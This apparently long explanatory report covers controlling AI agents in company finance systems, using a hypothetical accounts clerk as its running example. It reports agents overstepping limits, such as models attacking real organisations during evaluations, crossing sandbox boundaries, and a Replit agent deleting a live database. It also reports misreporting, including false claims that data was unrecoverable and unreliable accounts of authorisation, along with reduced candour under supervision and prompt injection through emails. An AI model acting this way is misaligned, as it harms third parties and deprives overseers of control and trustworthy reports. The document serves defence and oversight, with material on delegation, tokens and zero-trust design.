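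Anthropic learned of this only by going back through its records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found three incidents, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in transcripts the review had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

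The September assessment compares how the models reacted to signs that the systems were real. For three of the incidents, Anthropic also restarted the model from points in the original transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it could see.

| Model | Reaction during the incident | Result of the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued | A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero |
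| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained the signs away as features of a simulation and continued | Stronger signs changed what it wrote but had little effect on what it did |
| Internal research model | Investigated, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped after recognising a real company | Only 5.5% of re-runs from that last point stopped within ten actions |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to give up when its target became unreachable, but the command failed, and it went on to attack a third party | None |

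The Mythos 5 case is the most worrying. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions. It then published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased.

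These models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it also ran simulations of ordinary technical work in which the model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic designed these simulations to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an office agent will face such a task.

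Wording an agent's limits as instructions can help. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advised outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A claim can turn out to be false, and the model then has to work out what follows. If the clerk's agent reads "you can't change supplier records" and finds that it can, it may conclude that someone has widened its job, whereas the instruction "don't change supplier records" would still apply.

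But instructions can lose their effect as an agent works. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A rule at the top of an agent's instructions may be hundreds of steps old by the time it matters, so the systems themselves have to enforce the important limits.

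An agent also needs a way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping each time. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every re-run that began shortly after its target disappeared. The clerk's agent could have a similar option that sends an invoice to a named person and counts as finished work. The company should test this option with an invoice that matches no purchase order, and check that the invoice reaches that person and that the agent doesn't look for another way to pay it.

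### Working at human speed

A code freeze also depends on people refraining from making changes. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin tried and recovered it.

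Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Separating the databases is the stronger repair, because the freeze had been only a request and the agent could still write to the live database throughout.

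A person can also delete a database in seconds, so speed doesn't fully explain the loss. Speed matters more when the damage consists of many small steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. If a person had been doing this by hand, a colleague would probably have noticed and objected long before they finished.

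Many systems don't limit how many changes a logged-in user can make, because people typed too slowly to need a limit. Websites commonly limit password guesses, but an accounting system may let a logged-in clerk change any number of supplier records. Suppose the clerk changes three suppliers' bank account numbers in a typical month. A limit of five changes a day would not inconvenience the clerk. If an agent misunderstood an instruction and started changing every supplier's number, the limit would stop it after five.

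The company can look for missing limits by taking the clerk's busiest day from the logs and asking what would happen if the agent did a hundred times as much by lunchtime. It should also check what each limit applies to, because a per-login limit would allow ten times as much activity if the company later ran ten copies of the agent under ten logins.

Holding payments at the bank until the end of the day helps where limits don't, because somebody has a few hours to cancel them. Suppliers will sometimes complain, and urgent payments will need a way around the delay. A person should control that bypass.

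Endurance matters as well as speed. A clerk who can't find a purchase order eventually gives up, whereas the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

### Asking a person to approve

Companies commonly respond to these failures by making a person approve the agent's actions. Coding agents provide the best evidence on how well that works, because many ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

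A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will accept those 97. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people also reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

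The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, so an accountant looking at the company's bank balance may well do better. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, anyone who has clicked through a long series of pop-ups would expect the decline over a session, and there is no obvious reason why payment approvals would be different.

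People also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point told Claude Code to skip permission checks or to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks disabled. The company installing the agent should find out whether its staff can do this, because even if its written policy is that a person approves every action, the settings staff use may not require it.

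Automated checks also make mistakes. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. In an accounts department, a check could likewise treat "Sort out the overdue invoices" as consent to actions the user did not intend.

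Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people in one study missed six out of seven dangerous commands. The recommendation makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for the reviewer to read each change properly.

This is a problem for the clerk's manager, who now confirms every payment and will get used to pressing yes. Ordinary software has already compared each invoice with its order, so the daily list could put first-time payees, recently changed bank accounts and unusual amounts at the top. The company can also measure the manager's attention by having a colleague add a fictitious payment to the list once a month and record whether the manager refuses it. The software will never send this payment, even if the manager approves it.

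The manager should see the supplier's record and the purchase order, not a summary written by the agent. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its check for the same reason. A busy manager who reads "routine payment, matches order" could be misled in the same way.

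### Keeping duties separate

Finance departments have long divided tasks so that no one person can complete them alone, a practice called separation of duties. For example, one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Software teams similarly have a second person review code before it goes live. Under either arrangement, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and a mistake has to get past two people.

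An agent can undermine the division of a task between two people in ways that an organisation chart won't show. It may inherit both halves of the task, as it would with the clerk's access, which includes approving colleagues' expenses when their manager is away. Or the company may give each half to a different agent running on the same model. The two agents have separate logins, but if both read the same invoice, the same sentence in it can mislead both.

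A second approver also adds less protection than people expect. If two reviewers each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, together they catch about 25%. They catch fewer when each assumes the other has looked carefully.

One such case at Amazon was disputed. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but did not need it in this case.

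Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. It also said the interruption affected only the service that customers use to examine their spending, and only in one region.

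The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. The permissions made the deletion possible, as Amazon says, but many engineers hold broader permissions than they should, and most would hesitate before deleting a working environment to fix a fault in it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person would help, whether a person or an AI agent was making the change.

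Mandatory review takes more of reviewers' time as the agent's output grows. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes, and a second person is supposed to read each of them. If the number of reviewers stays the same, either changes wait longer or each one gets less attention. Reduced attention is harder to notice than a delay, so the company should track how long reviewers spend on a change and how often they send one back.

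For the accounts agent, the company only needs to list the pairs of steps that it wants different people to perform, such as creating a supplier and paying it, and then try to complete both steps of each pair using only the access its agents hold. At least one step in each pair should need a person, or ordinary software that applies a fixed rule and doesn't read the invoice's text.

### Treating a model as an insider

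The remaining procedures depend on what happens after something goes wrong. An employee who diverts a payment can expect to lose their job and perhaps face prosecution, and the log records whose login made the payment. On October 10, 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should manage AI models much as they manage powerful employees.

Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports Nadella's argument that companies should treat every advanced model as an insider risk. Engineers could trace what traditional software did to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or its weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies still give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. The argument holds even if models aren't malicious, because any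 capable actor with access to important systems can make a mistake, and an attacker can compromise it.

Nadella proposes seven principles. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Each significant action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks. They should decide for themselves what a model can access and do, and their audits shouldn't rely on the model under review. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. When something goes wrong, the people affected should hear about it quickly.

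Microsoft sells both AI agents and software for controlling access, so the argument suits its business, but much of it is sound. Companies already give powerful employees an identity, limit their privileges, log their activity and set boundaries, and these measures work on an account whether a person or an AI agent is using it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026) takes the comparison further. It argues that in a government agency, the risk from a model whose goals differ from what its developers or users intended can be indistinguishable in practice from the risk posed by staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes haven't adapted.

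Of these checks, deterrence transfers least well from people to agents. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose, and the company can't take it to court. Telling it that somebody is watching may change only what it writes. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read. The effect was modest, but it suggests that supervision may make an agent less candid.

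A clerk who is reprimanded will remember it, but an agent may start its next session with no record of a correction unless somebody has added it to the standing instructions. If an agent repeats a mistake after being corrected, the company should change the agent's permissions, because a sterner instruction will probably fail too.

Investigators normally interview the employee, too, but an agent's answers may be unreliable. In response to Anthropic's follow-up questions, Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it was authorised to enter the real company's system. When asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a chance of real harm, but when asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be recovered. An investigator should work from records that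 the agent couldn't edit and treat its explanation as a lead to check.

Insider-risk programmes also look for warning signs that make sense only for people, such as a resignation letter, money trouble or logins at three in the morning. An agent may work at three every morning and open more files in an hour than the clerk does in a month. Comparing it with the clerk would produce constant false alarms, and switching the alarms off would leave the agent unmonitored. Comparing the agent's activity with its assigned work is more useful, because opening a salary file then counts as unusual even if the agent has opened a thousand invoices that day.

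An agent also can't build up a record of trust as an employee does. Companies often widen someone's access after years of good conduct, assuming they will still be dealing with the same person. But an update can replace an agent's model overnight. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Another update could make behaviour worse, so a company should repeat its tests whenever the model changes and not carry over permissions granted to the previous model.

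Consequences can still influence the people around the agent. Constantin reports Nadella's view that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. The company should therefore name someone who answers for the agent's payments and has the authority to stop it and enough time to look at what it does. It should also practise having a deputy stop the agent halfway through a batch while that person is asleep.

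An auditor cannot easily tell who took an action when the agent uses the clerk's login. If the agent pays a false invoice while the clerk is on holiday, the audit trail records the payment under the clerk's name, and the auditor may blame the clerk. A dishonest clerk could also make a payment while on holiday and blame the agent, and the log would not show which of them made it.

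## Give the agent its own identity and a limited grant

The auditor can't tell the agent's payments from the clerk's because both use the clerk's login. Red Hat, a software company, calls this impersonation, where the agent takes on a person's full identity and can do whatever that person can. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity and the person gives it a limited grant.

| | Impersonation | Delegation |
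|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Everything the clerk can do | What the clerk's grant covers |
| Log entry | "Clerk prepared payment 118" | "Payment agent prepared payment 118 for clerk" |
| Revocation | Cancelling the login locks the clerk out too | The company can cut off the agent while the clerk keeps working |

Under either arrangement, staff also have to stop the agent itself. OpenAI points out that cancelling a credential doesn't halt work already under way.

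A company can instead give the agent an ordinary account with no link to any person. The log then shows which agent acted, but not who asked it to. Anyone who can give the agent instructions can also use whatever its account allows. An intern who isn't allowed to open the salary budgets could ask an agent with access to open them, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

### Why impersonation remains common

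Impersonation takes almost no work to set up. A developer passes the clerk's token to the agent, and every service that accepts the token treats the agent as the clerk. With a browser agent, the developer doesn't need to pass a token because the clerk is already logged in.

Delegation works only if the services support it, and many cannot recognise an agent acting for a person. Red Hat's *The last mile* proposes a gateway that translates a delegation token into a form each outside service accepts. Amazon's cloud service can enforce the narrower permissions itself, while other services need a filter in front of them.

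If the clerk's bank offers only one kind of login, the gateway would have to hold that login and apply the limits itself. The bank's log would still show the clerk, so the company would need the gateway's log to learn which agent had acted. The gateway would also become a valuable target, since it could do everything the clerk can do at the bank.

Repeated consent screens are another obstacle, because the standard Model Context Protocol (MCP) arrangement requires every employee to authorise every server separately. According to the official MCP blog, this pushes people towards "brittle workarounds". An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, now stable, lets administrators decide access once through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. Employees then log in once, and their approved servers connect automatically. Okta was the first identity provider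 to support the extension, and Anthropic has built it into Claude.

The extension gives security staff one place to set policy and one audit trail. But it bases access on the groups and roles an employee already has, so at the first login an assistant could connect to tools from a project the clerk left long ago. The company still has to write a separate, shorter access list for the agent.

### A delegated request, step by step

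OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without revealing the password. RFC 8693 extends OAuth with token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that combines token exchange with separate identities for programs.

Suppose the agent that reads the company's invoices may also look up mistyped order numbers in the purchase-order archive. A request could work like this:

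1. The clerk logs in through the identity provider and receives a token that identifies the clerk.
2. The agent proves its workload identity, which identifies a running program much as a login identifies a person. A separate system checks details such as which software is running and where, then issues a certificate. In Red Hat's demonstration, certificates last an hour.
3. The agent's software presents both proofs to an authorisation server, which issues a new short-lived token. This token names the clerk and the agent, and permits only reading orders in the archive.
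4. The software sends the new token to the archive with the request.
5. The archive checks that the token is genuine, still valid and meant for the archive, and that company policy lets this agent read this order for this clerk. It then records both names.

Ping Identity's *Securing agentic workflows with token exchange and workload identity* describes a similar design that uses the agent's workload credential as the second proof and issues a new token each time a request passes to another service.

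The language model doesn't need to see any of these credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says the model must not have access to them. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. If only the surrounding software holds a token, a stranger's email can't get the model to reveal it.

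Kasselman and colleagues also say that a click on "approve" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation. The authorisation server should ask the person directly, for example through an app on their phone. This matches the manager's confirmation of payments. However, they acknowledge in their draft that the existing protocol for such requests doesn't suit approvals in the middle of a task.

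The draft doesn't explain how "process this month's invoices" becomes a list of permissions, which is probably the hardest part. If the model writes that list after reading a stranger's email, the email can influence which permissions the agent requests. A person can write the list in advance for routine work such as invoices, but that is much harder for an agent whose tasks change every day.

Designs also differ on where the two names go in a token. Red Hat's demonstration puts the agent in the main "subject" field and the person in an "actor" field. Kasselman and colleagues put the person in the subject field and the agent in a field for the application. A service built for one layout could misread the other and treat the agent as the person, so a company that buys parts from several suppliers should check that the parts all use the same layout.

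### What a thief can do with a token

MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who finds one in a log file or a crash report can send requests that look legitimate.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) limits where a stolen token works. The agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, and each server must reject tokens meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the token it received to the next service. If both the archive and the accounting system follow these rules, a token stolen from the archive would not work at the accounting system.

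A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. But agents that work for hours often also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login. If someone steals the refresh token, limiting each access token to ten minutes gives little protection. The company has to protect refresh tokens more carefully than access tokens and be able to cancel them.

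A holder-bound token works only with a secret key that stays with the agent's software. The authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. When the software makes a request, it uses the secret key to produce a proof that the archive can check against the token. The proof doesn't reveal the key, so a thief who copies only the token can't produce a new proof.

Red Hat's demonstration requires every program to present its own certificate when it connects, which stops an outsider who has only a copied token. But a compromised program inside the company also has a valid certificate. To stop that program from using a copied token, the archive would have to check that the certificate and the token belong to the same agent.

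Holder binding is only as good as the protection of the key. In one test in *Delegation Without Trust*, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the agent's workload identity. Special hardware can make the key harder to copy. Running the agent somewhere other than the clerk's computer also helps, because a clerk who can use the agent's key can still make a payment and blame the agent.

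For payments, a transaction token is narrower still. Kasselman and colleagues describe a token tied to one transaction and its details, including the amount. Someone who copied the token for a $900 payment couldn't use it to send $9,000.

### Rights that can only narrow

Red Hat calculates an agent's permissions from two lists, one of what the person may do and one of what the agent may do. The agent gets only the permissions that appear on both. In mathematical notation, with ∩ standing for the overlap of two sets:

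effective permissions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

For the clerk and the agent that reads invoices, the sets might be:

- Clerk: {read invoices, read purchase orders, change supplier records, prepare payments, approve expenses}
- Invoice agent: {read invoices, read purchase orders, read contracts}
- Overlap: {read invoices, read purchase orders}

The agent can't prepare a payment for the clerk, because payments aren't on its own list. It can read contracts for a lawyer but not for the clerk, who has no right to see them. The pattern therefore also covers the case of the intern and the salary budgets.

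If the invoice agent passes a foreign invoice to a translation agent whose list is {read invoices, read personnel files}, the overlap of all three sets is {read invoices}. Adding an agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add them.

In Red Hat's example, a user named Bob has rights to Finance and Admin documents and can open three of five test documents, one of them public. Bob delegates to an agent with rights to Finance and Engineering. The overlap is Finance, so the agent can open only the finance report and the public document.

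The benefit depends on how little the agent itself can access. Red Hat's demonstration also includes a general reviewing agent with access to every department. When Bob uses that agent, the overlap between their permissions is everything Bob can open, so it limits access no more than impersonation would. A company in a hurry will be tempted to set up all its agents this way.

The demonstration refuses any request that has no person behind it. That is a good default, but it doesn't suit an agent that processes invoices every night, even when the clerk is on holiday. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to obtain authorisation on its own behalf. If the company uses that option, it should give the night job its own short list of permissions and name someone responsible for it.

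The system also has to enforce the narrowing as a grant passes from one agent to the next. The authorisation server can issue a narrower token at each step, but token exchange guarantees this only if the server's policy requires it. *Delegation Without Trust* describes an alternative, used in token designs called macaroons and Biscuit, that lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them. An invoice agent with a token for reading invoices could add "only invoice 118" before passing the token to the translator. These tokens are a modern form of the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

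Narrowing a grant doesn't limit the information that agents pass to each other. If the invoice agent pastes a purchase order into its request to the translator, the translator can read the order even though it can't open the archive.

MCP's rules can also widen a grant over time. When an agent's token lacks a permission, the server can specify which one is needed, and the agent's software should then request a token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This avoids repeated interruptions, but by the end of a long task the agent may hold every permission it has needed. OpenAI prefers extra permissions that expire. For example, a permission for an unusual step could lapse once that step is finished.

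### Eight requirements and a test

*Delegation Without Trust*, by Panduranga Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi (August 2026), assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes and examines whether the agent can still exceed its grant. It sets out eight requirements and compares them with four common ways of building agents: the developer toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and MCP's authorisation specification.

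| Requirement | Rating of MCP |
|---|---|
| Trace each grant back to a person | Partial |
| Narrow the grant each time it passes on | Absent |
| Bind credentials to their holder | Partial |
| Keep credentials short-lived | Provided |
| Replace keys automatically | Partial |
| Cancel access promptly everywhere | Partial |
| Keep a complete record that shows tampering | Absent |
| Make access decisions outside the model | Partial |

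The three toolkits provided none of the eight by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and watched which tool calls went through. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP.

None of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so the result means that developers have to add one, which some may not realise. A separate audit that the paper cites also found that LangGraph and two other products don't check the details of each action by default.

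The MCP ratings are less reliable. A second table in the same paper gives MCP different ratings for replacing keys, cancelling access and keeping records. The paper is also generous in crediting MCP with short-lived credentials, because the specification only recommends them and makes authorisation optional.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools and issues narrower tokens. It also acts as a small policy enforcement point, checking each request outside the model and allowing or blocking it. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

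Another test used 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. An agent passed part of its work to a second agent, which an attacker had taken over. The second agent could carry out all 8,100 actions when it received the first agent's broad bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

The size of that drop is weak evidence of what a real company would see, because 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that Dantuluri and Sundi gave the second agent and 8,100 is the size of the environment they built. They acknowledge this and put more weight on the fact that the broker's figure doesn't grow with the environment. A company could therefore connect another hundred systems without exposing them to an agent that has no grant for them.

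Dantuluri and Sundi used scripted agents in the test and leave a trial with a live model to future work. They haven't released the broker's code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield that follows the same principles, so they had a commercial reason to find a gap and fill it.

They also didn't measure harm within the granted task. One of the 1.5 actions could be "prepare a payment", which might be all an attacker needs.

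The broker took about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop. A deployed broker would also have to send messages across a network, but the delay would still be small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The main burden is the staff time needed to run the broker and keep its lists correct.

### Where the standards stand

MCP's authorisation rules last changed on July 28, 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements and finds no fundamentally new concepts in them. Several of the refinements help an agent's software identify which authorisation server it's dealing with, which matters when one agent connects to tools from many companies.

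The rules don't apply to a local tool that connects through stdio instead of a network address. Such a tool takes its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on. If those settings contain a permanent key, a thief can use the key until somebody replaces it. Kasselman and colleagues call permanent keys an "antipattern", a common but poor solution.

Many servers don't follow the existing rules. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

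WIMSE, an IETF working group that deals with the identities of programs, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 9, 2026 the group's own version had replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, not that it's a finished standard. The draft's six editors, who work for companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, deliberately combined existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol.

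IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting, records broad support for the draft and some criticism. Yaron Sheffer, who favoured adopting it, said it felt more like a "shopping list of standards" and didn't make clear how the parts fit together. Another participant wanted it to cover chains of several agents. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said the question of how to authenticate agents came up in every conversation with large companies.

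At another June meeting, according to IETF (2026) minutes, a member of the OAuth group reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months and called the number overwhelming. The member had used Claude to find and sort the drafts.

Some of the specifications a company might want are unfinished. MCP's "stable" enterprise extension relies on a grant that was an IETF draft in April. A method for carrying identity and authorisation between organisations was still a draft in July. A proposal for narrowing grants as they pass from agent to agent was an individual's draft in September, and no IETF group had adopted it.

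NIST has moved more slowly. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link that action to a person's approval. They propose a laboratory demonstration and a practical guide based on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP. The project would cover agents inside organisations but initially exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, such as one a supplier might use to chase a payment.

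NIST took comments until April 2 and received more than 600 formal responses. Galluzzo (2026) still called the demonstration "planned" in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November 10 conference session.

A company doesn't have to wait for all this. OAuth and certificates for programs are well established, and token exchange has been a standard since 2020. One agent working for one clerk on the company's own systems needs little else. The standards are weakest for chains of agents and links between companies, so a cautious company would avoid both for now.

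### Setting it up at the clerk's company

The company can start with the systems it controls, giving the invoice agent and the payment agent separate identities, each with a short list of permissions. It can then connect the archive and the accounting system to its authorisation server. If the accounting system doesn't support delegation, a separate account with few permissions is still better than the clerk's login, provided only finance staff can instruct the agent and another log records who gave each instruction.

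The bank will probably be last. Until it can recognise the agent separately, sending it a payment file avoids the problem.

A tester can then check several things:

- **Logs.** An auditor picks ten entries at random and says whether the clerk or an agent took each action, and for whom. If the auditor has to ask the clerk, the logs aren't good enough.
- **Permissions.** The tester asks the agent's software to do something the clerk may do but the agent may not, then something the agent may do but the clerk may not. The service should refuse both.
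- **Stolen tokens.** The tester takes a token made for the test and presents it from another computer, then to a different service. Both attempts should fail. If the first succeeds, the company is using bearer tokens and should keep their lifetimes short.
- **Revocation.** The company cancels the agent's access in the middle of a harmless task and times how long its requests keep working. The clerk should notice nothing.

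The revocation test matters even for products that are supposed to revoke access instantly. According to Model Context Protocol, when a company using the enterprise extension cancels an employee's access at the identity provider, the change takes effect immediately across all the employee's MCP applications. But a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time may keep accepting a token it received earlier. If tokens last an hour, the agent could keep working for most of that hour after people believe it has stopped.

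## Check every request under zero trust

A server that still accepts a token after the company has cancelled the agent's access is relying on an old decision. Zero-trust architecture aims to have the system make a new decision when someone asks for access.

### From guarded networks to guarded services

Companies traditionally put a firewall around their network and gave people inside it wide access. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, publicized the weakness of this arrangement. The US Department of Defense published a plan called "black core" to protect individual transactions instead of the network around them. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" and set out the idea in 2010.

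Google put similar ideas into practice after a 2009 break-in. Under its BeyondCorp programme, which it described publicly in 2014, an employee's access depended on who they were and the state of their device. Being in a Google office no longer gave them extra access.

These projects dealt with employees who worked outside the office and with intruders who got past the firewall and moved freely from machine to machine. The early designs offered little protection against an authorised program that chooses the wrong action.

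The standard reference is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication usually known as SP 800-207. It describes zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation treats as already compromised. It has seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
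2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic inside its own network.
3. It grants access to each resource separately, for one session, with the fewest privileges the task needs.
4. Its policy takes account of changing facts, such as the state of the device and recent behaviour.
5. It monitors the security of every device and program it owns or works with.
6. It authenticates and authorises before allowing access, and does so again as circumstances change.
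7. It collects information about its systems and uses it to improve its policy.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The tenets also leave room for interpretation about how often access is checked. Their definition of zero trust refers to a decision for each request, but the third tenet requires one only for each session, and the check on the requester may have happened "sometime recently". This makes little difference for a clerk who logs in to look up one order. An agent may make several hundred requests in a session, so the company should find out whether its product decides on each request or only on each session.

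Rose and colleagues compare the older approach to an airport. Passengers go through security once, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have passed it. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each service, which leaves little space behind it where anyone can move around unchecked.

### The components that decide

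The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection and issuing any temporary credential. The request has to pass through the policy enforcement point, usually a gateway in front of the service. These components communicate over a separate channel that ordinary programs can't reach directly.

The policy engine uses a list of users and programs, the known state of each device, the requirements of the service, records of past activity and reports of current attacks. It can apply fixed criteria, all of which must be met, or give each signal a weight and grant access if the total score is high enough. Fixed criteria seem safer for payments, because with a score an approved computer could make up for suspicious behaviour.

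Some engines judge each request on its own, while others also consider what the same user has done recently. Rose and colleagues prefer engines that use this history, because an attack that stays within the user's role may otherwise go undetected. In one of their examples, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, and the engine sends an alert if the number suddenly passes 100. In another, an accountant tries to open the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar place. Both examples assume a person's working day, so the company would have to write different alerts for an agent.

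### One payment, step by step

Suppose the clerk's company has given the agent its own identity but hasn't yet split the job, so one agent both reads the invoices and prepares the payments. The agent requests a $900 payment to a supplier for invoice 118.

1. The agent's software sends the request to a gateway in front of the payment service, along with a token (obtained through token exchange) that names both the clerk and the agent. The gateway is the policy enforcement point, and the payment service accepts connections from nowhere else.
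2. The gateway passes the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine checks that the token is genuine and current, and that the request comes from the agent's registered computer with its security updates installed.
4. It checks that the clerk and the agent may both prepare payments, that the payee is an approved supplier, and that $900 is within the agent's limit.
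5. It compares the request with the agent's recent activity.
6. It records its decision. If it approves, the policy administrator issues a credential for this session and tells the gateway to open a connection.
7. The gateway lets the request through, monitors the connection and closes it when the payment is ready. The manager then confirms the payee and the amount on a phone.

The company has to add its own checks on payee and amount, because SP 800-207 mainly covers who may reach a resource and from what device. A gateway that handles only an encrypted connection to the payment service can't distinguish a $900 payment from a $9,000 one. To check the payee and amount, the company needs either a gateway that can read the request or a check inside the payment service.

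None of these steps examines the email that led the agent to make the request.

### Four payments that meet the same checks

The same system might receive four other payment requests, all of which the company would want to stop:

- **Stolen token.** A thief copies the agent's token from a log file and sends a payment request from a laptop at home.
- **Mistaken agent.** After a connection fault, the agent pays invoice 118 a second time.
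- **Manipulated agent.** A supplier whose bill the company disputes sends an email with a hidden instruction to pay it today, and the agent does.
- **Agent exceeding its task.** The agent renews the document-signing subscription because it needs the service to finish its work. The vendor is an approved supplier.

| Check | Stolen token | Mistaken agent | Manipulated agent | Agent exceeding its task |
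|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is genuine and current | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The request comes from the agent's computer | **Stopped** | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The clerk and the agent may prepare payments | | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The payee and amount are within limits | | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The activity looks normal | | Passes | Passes | Passes |
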